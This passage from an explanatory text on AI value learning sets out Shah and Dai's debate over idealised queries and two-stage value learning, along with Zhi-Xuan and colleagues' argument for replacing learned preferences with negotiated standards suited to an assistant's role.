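An extreme form of idealised query puts the whole person in an imaginary situation. When Shah set out the case for and against ambitious value learning, he assumed for the sake of argument that the learner could place people in any simulated environment, with false memories of their lives up to then, and watch what they did. Dai objected that people with different life experiences may become different people with different values, in which case the learner would have collected the values of many people other than those it started with.

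Dai suggested learning in two stages instead. The AI would first ask people how they want their lives to go until they have worked out what they value. They might ask for a safe and supportive place to think and talk with others, with some help from the AI and no strong outside pressure on their views. The AI would then work out which future lives fit that description and learn each person's values only from those lives. This idealises the chooser, as theories of informed preference do, but lets actual people decide how they are idealised.

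Shah objected that the proposal hard-codes the assumption that people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. They might say they want freedom from manipulation when they would be better off letting the AI argue with them about their values. Dai agreed and gave a personal example. Dai wants autonomy only because there is no safe way to let an AI do the persuading, and would probably give some of it up if there were. Shah acknowledged that the method might still come close enough to give people a very good future.

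The first stage can also fail to settle which values the person would end up with. Suppose someone would be equally content to spend ten years thinking in a monastery or at a university, and would come out devout from one and sceptical from the other. Their answer about how they want to live permits both, so the learner has to weigh the two outcomes by a rule the person never chose. One participant in the discussion hoped that such endpoints would cluster around what a person already cares about most. Nobody can test this, but if the endpoints do cluster, the learner could probably find much the same values by asking ordinary questions now.

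### Asking what a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the aim these proposals share. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, that some values can't be measured on one scale, and that preferences change with time and context. If so, there may be no single long-run preference for an ambitious learner to find. They accept learning a reward function for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. That supports Christiano's narrow approach, but for a different reason from his, which is mostly that the ambitious approach may be too hard.

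For assistants with a broad remit, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards that suit the assistant's role and that everyone with a stake should negotiate. Suppose an assistant booking a couple's holiday asks one of them, "Would you like me to read your partner's messages to find out when they're free?" Some people would say yes, and a learner would record that as a preference. If the assistant asked whether a good assistant should read a partner's messages without permission, many of the same people would say no, and the partner would have a say too. Both questions concern a feasible action, since the assistant could easily read the messages, but each calls for a different standard, as the questions about outcomes and decisions did in the delivery game.

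The critique also affects which answers a query should allow. If someone can't rank a career against time with their children, a forced choice produces a number that doesn't reflect any preference they have. A learner that accepted "I can't compare these" and asked for the reasons on each side would lose some precision but avoid inventing a trade-off. Questions about roles won't remove disagreement, since people differ about what a good assistant should do, and wording can sway those answers too. But people can debate a standard in public before the assistant acts on it, whereas an assistant that asks each user in private relies on whoever happens to be there.
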